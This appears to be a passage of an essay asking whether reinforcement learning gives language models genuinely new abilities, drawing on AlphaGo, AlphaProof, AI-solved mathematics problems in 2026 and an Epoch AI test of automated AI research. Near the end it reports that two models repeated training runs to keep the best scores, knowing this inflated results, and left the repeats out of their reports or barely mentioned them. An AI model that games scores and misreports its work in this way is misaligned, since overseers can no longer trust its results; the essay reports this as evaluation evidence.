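*KARL* (2026) used RL to train an agent to search for information and compared the agent with its base model, GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of training, the agent's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. The agent also began to solve training problems that the base model had failed in all sixteen attempts. *KARL* calls this direct evidence of new capabilities, but a base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing it sixteen times in a row. Yue and colleagues' base models often needed far more than sixteen attempts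 to catch up with the RL-trained models.

A model that seems to have gained an ability through RL may already have had it, which can become clear when the original model is given more attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but got right after RL. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples. These problems were easy, so the result is weak evidence about the hardest ones that RL-trained models solve. The same paper reports a run that continued for 2,000 updates after progress seemed to have stopped. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when answers were not penalized for wrong format, which the paper describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning. However, this was accuracy on a single attempt, and the base model might have found the same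 answers with more attempts.

Researchers can identify a new ability more easily when they control what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that change strings of letters and taught a model to apply each one. They then used RL to train it on problems that required applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had not practised, including some with more functions than any in its RL training. Training on the same data by predicting the next token did not have this effect. This is good evidence that RL can build an ability out of simpler ones, although the task was artificial and the model already knew the individual functions.

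Combining skills can quickly make a problem solvable. Suppose a solution takes three steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in a million attempts, and would need about 690,000 attempts for an even chance of one success. RL on that problem alone would almost never have a success to reinforce. If the model first practises the steps separately until it gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem 73% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which orders training problems so that each prepares the model for harder ones, can in this way extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

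AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random and improved in small steps through self-play and search. Its first network could not have matched the play of its last in any feasible number of attempts. If five of 250 legal moves are good, a player who picks at random has about one chance in 10¹²⁷ of finding a good move 75 times in a row. The limit that Yue and colleagues found therefore comes from particular training runs, not from learning through rewards in general.

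For language models, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved. It suggests that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do, but may add new behaviour when a task is just beyond its ability. That fits both Yue and colleagues' results and the experiments on combining skills.

### New moves in Go

The best-known example of a trained system doing something new to people is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win the game. Its policy network, which had learned from human games, estimated the chance that a person would play that move at about 1 in 10,000.

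Copying people cannot explain why AlphaGo chose this move. Its search gives a move with such a low probability only a very small bonus, so it must have kept returning to the move because the estimated results were good. Those estimates came partly from a value network that had learned from self-play. But neither the commentators' surprise nor AlphaGo's win proves that the move was good, because bad moves can also surprise commentators and AlphaGo might have won without this one.

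AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences are better evidence. Go professionals have studied the opening exchanges in the corners for centuries and recorded the ones that are fair to both sides. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero discovered several of these during training, played them often for a time, and later favored variations that professionals did not know. It also learned in a different order from people, taking a long time to learn ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board that human beginners learn early.

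A very strong program kept choosing these sequences. They clearly came from self-play and search, since Silver and colleagues published the training method.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind applied much the same method to mathematics in AlphaProof. Instead of a board position, AlphaProof has a list of statements left to prove, and its moves are proof steps. The proof checker Lean checks whether each step is valid. The team used a language model to translate about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. A bad translation did little harm, because it was still a precise statement that was either provable or not.

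At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. It generated many variations of each problem and trained on them for days. It probably could not have found these proofs in practice without that extra training. But the organisers already had solutions, so the results were not new to people.

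### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to solve problems that had no known solution. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs, and larger grids have almost two per point. Other arrangements do better, but in 1946 Erdős conjectured that their advantage could grow only very slowly. For any fixed c above zero, he expected the number of pairs to stay below n^(1 + c) once n was large enough. The model proved that this is false for some c.

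A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in July. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take several numbers and return equally many new ones, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches the space around each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1, and subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes it.

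The counterexample is a map in three variables that sends two different inputs to the same output, so it has no inverse. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) notes that the map is very quick to check but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle. It also reports that Levent Alpöge, who announced the map, credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

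On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems its model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Of the results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three results and repaired 14 others. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, so the model did not need a huge search for every problem.

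djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most in any earlier year was four. On 20 November, Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, even though one might expect computers to find mainly these, since a single example can refute a general claim. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

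Another objection is that the models only combine techniques that people had already invented, and some of the solutions do reuse known techniques. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite method of replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. Sauer found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common. Sauer also repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. If using a known method in an unexpected place counts as discovery when people do it, it should also count when models do it.

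The results of 2026 therefore show that systems made by adjusting parameters can find important results that were new to people. They do not show which kind of feedback made this possible, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published full details of how they trained these models. The ability could come from predicting text, imitating worked solutions, rewards, or some combination, and the search during the attempt may matter as much. OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results. To credit a proof to RL, someone would have to give the base model the same problem and tools, and a very large number of attempts.

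### Inventing a training method

AI systems have done much worse at a task close to the subject of these experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a better way to train language models. Epoch AI compared their attempts with the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues, which neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 hours of GPU time to develop ideas and run experiments.

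Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading. After adjusting for its slower training and leaving out gains that fell outside the task, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and most of that seemed to come from earlier methods that Sol could look up. Fable 5 did not improve on the starting point. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although they noted in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out.

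The contrast with mathematics may arise because the agents' success was harder to check. They had a score to improve, but each measurement required a training run that used a lot of computation, and the results varied randomly. If the scores of a useless method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A proof checker is quick and exact, and it rejects a false proof no matter how many times it is run. This makes it easier both to train a model on mathematics and to find out which of its ideas work.

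Other evidence suggests that checking is not the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably seen Hübotter and colleagues' paper in training. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. These models did not need to discover the idea, so at least part of the difficulty was making it work.

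The comparison is also uneven. OpenAI's model solved about 9% of the problems it tried, and people paid attention to the successes. Epoch AI set a single problem, and if two models each had a 9% chance of solving it, both would fail 83% of the time. A fairer comparison would use many research problems, some with quick and reliable scores and some without.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, has set up a task of the first kind, in which agents try to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in fewer steps. The standard set-up officially takes 3,250 steps but needs 3,290 to pass the company's own checks, so even this score may partly reflect luck. Any such comparison will also become outdated quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported fast progress on skills relevant to AI research and said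 these skills were becoming harder to measure.
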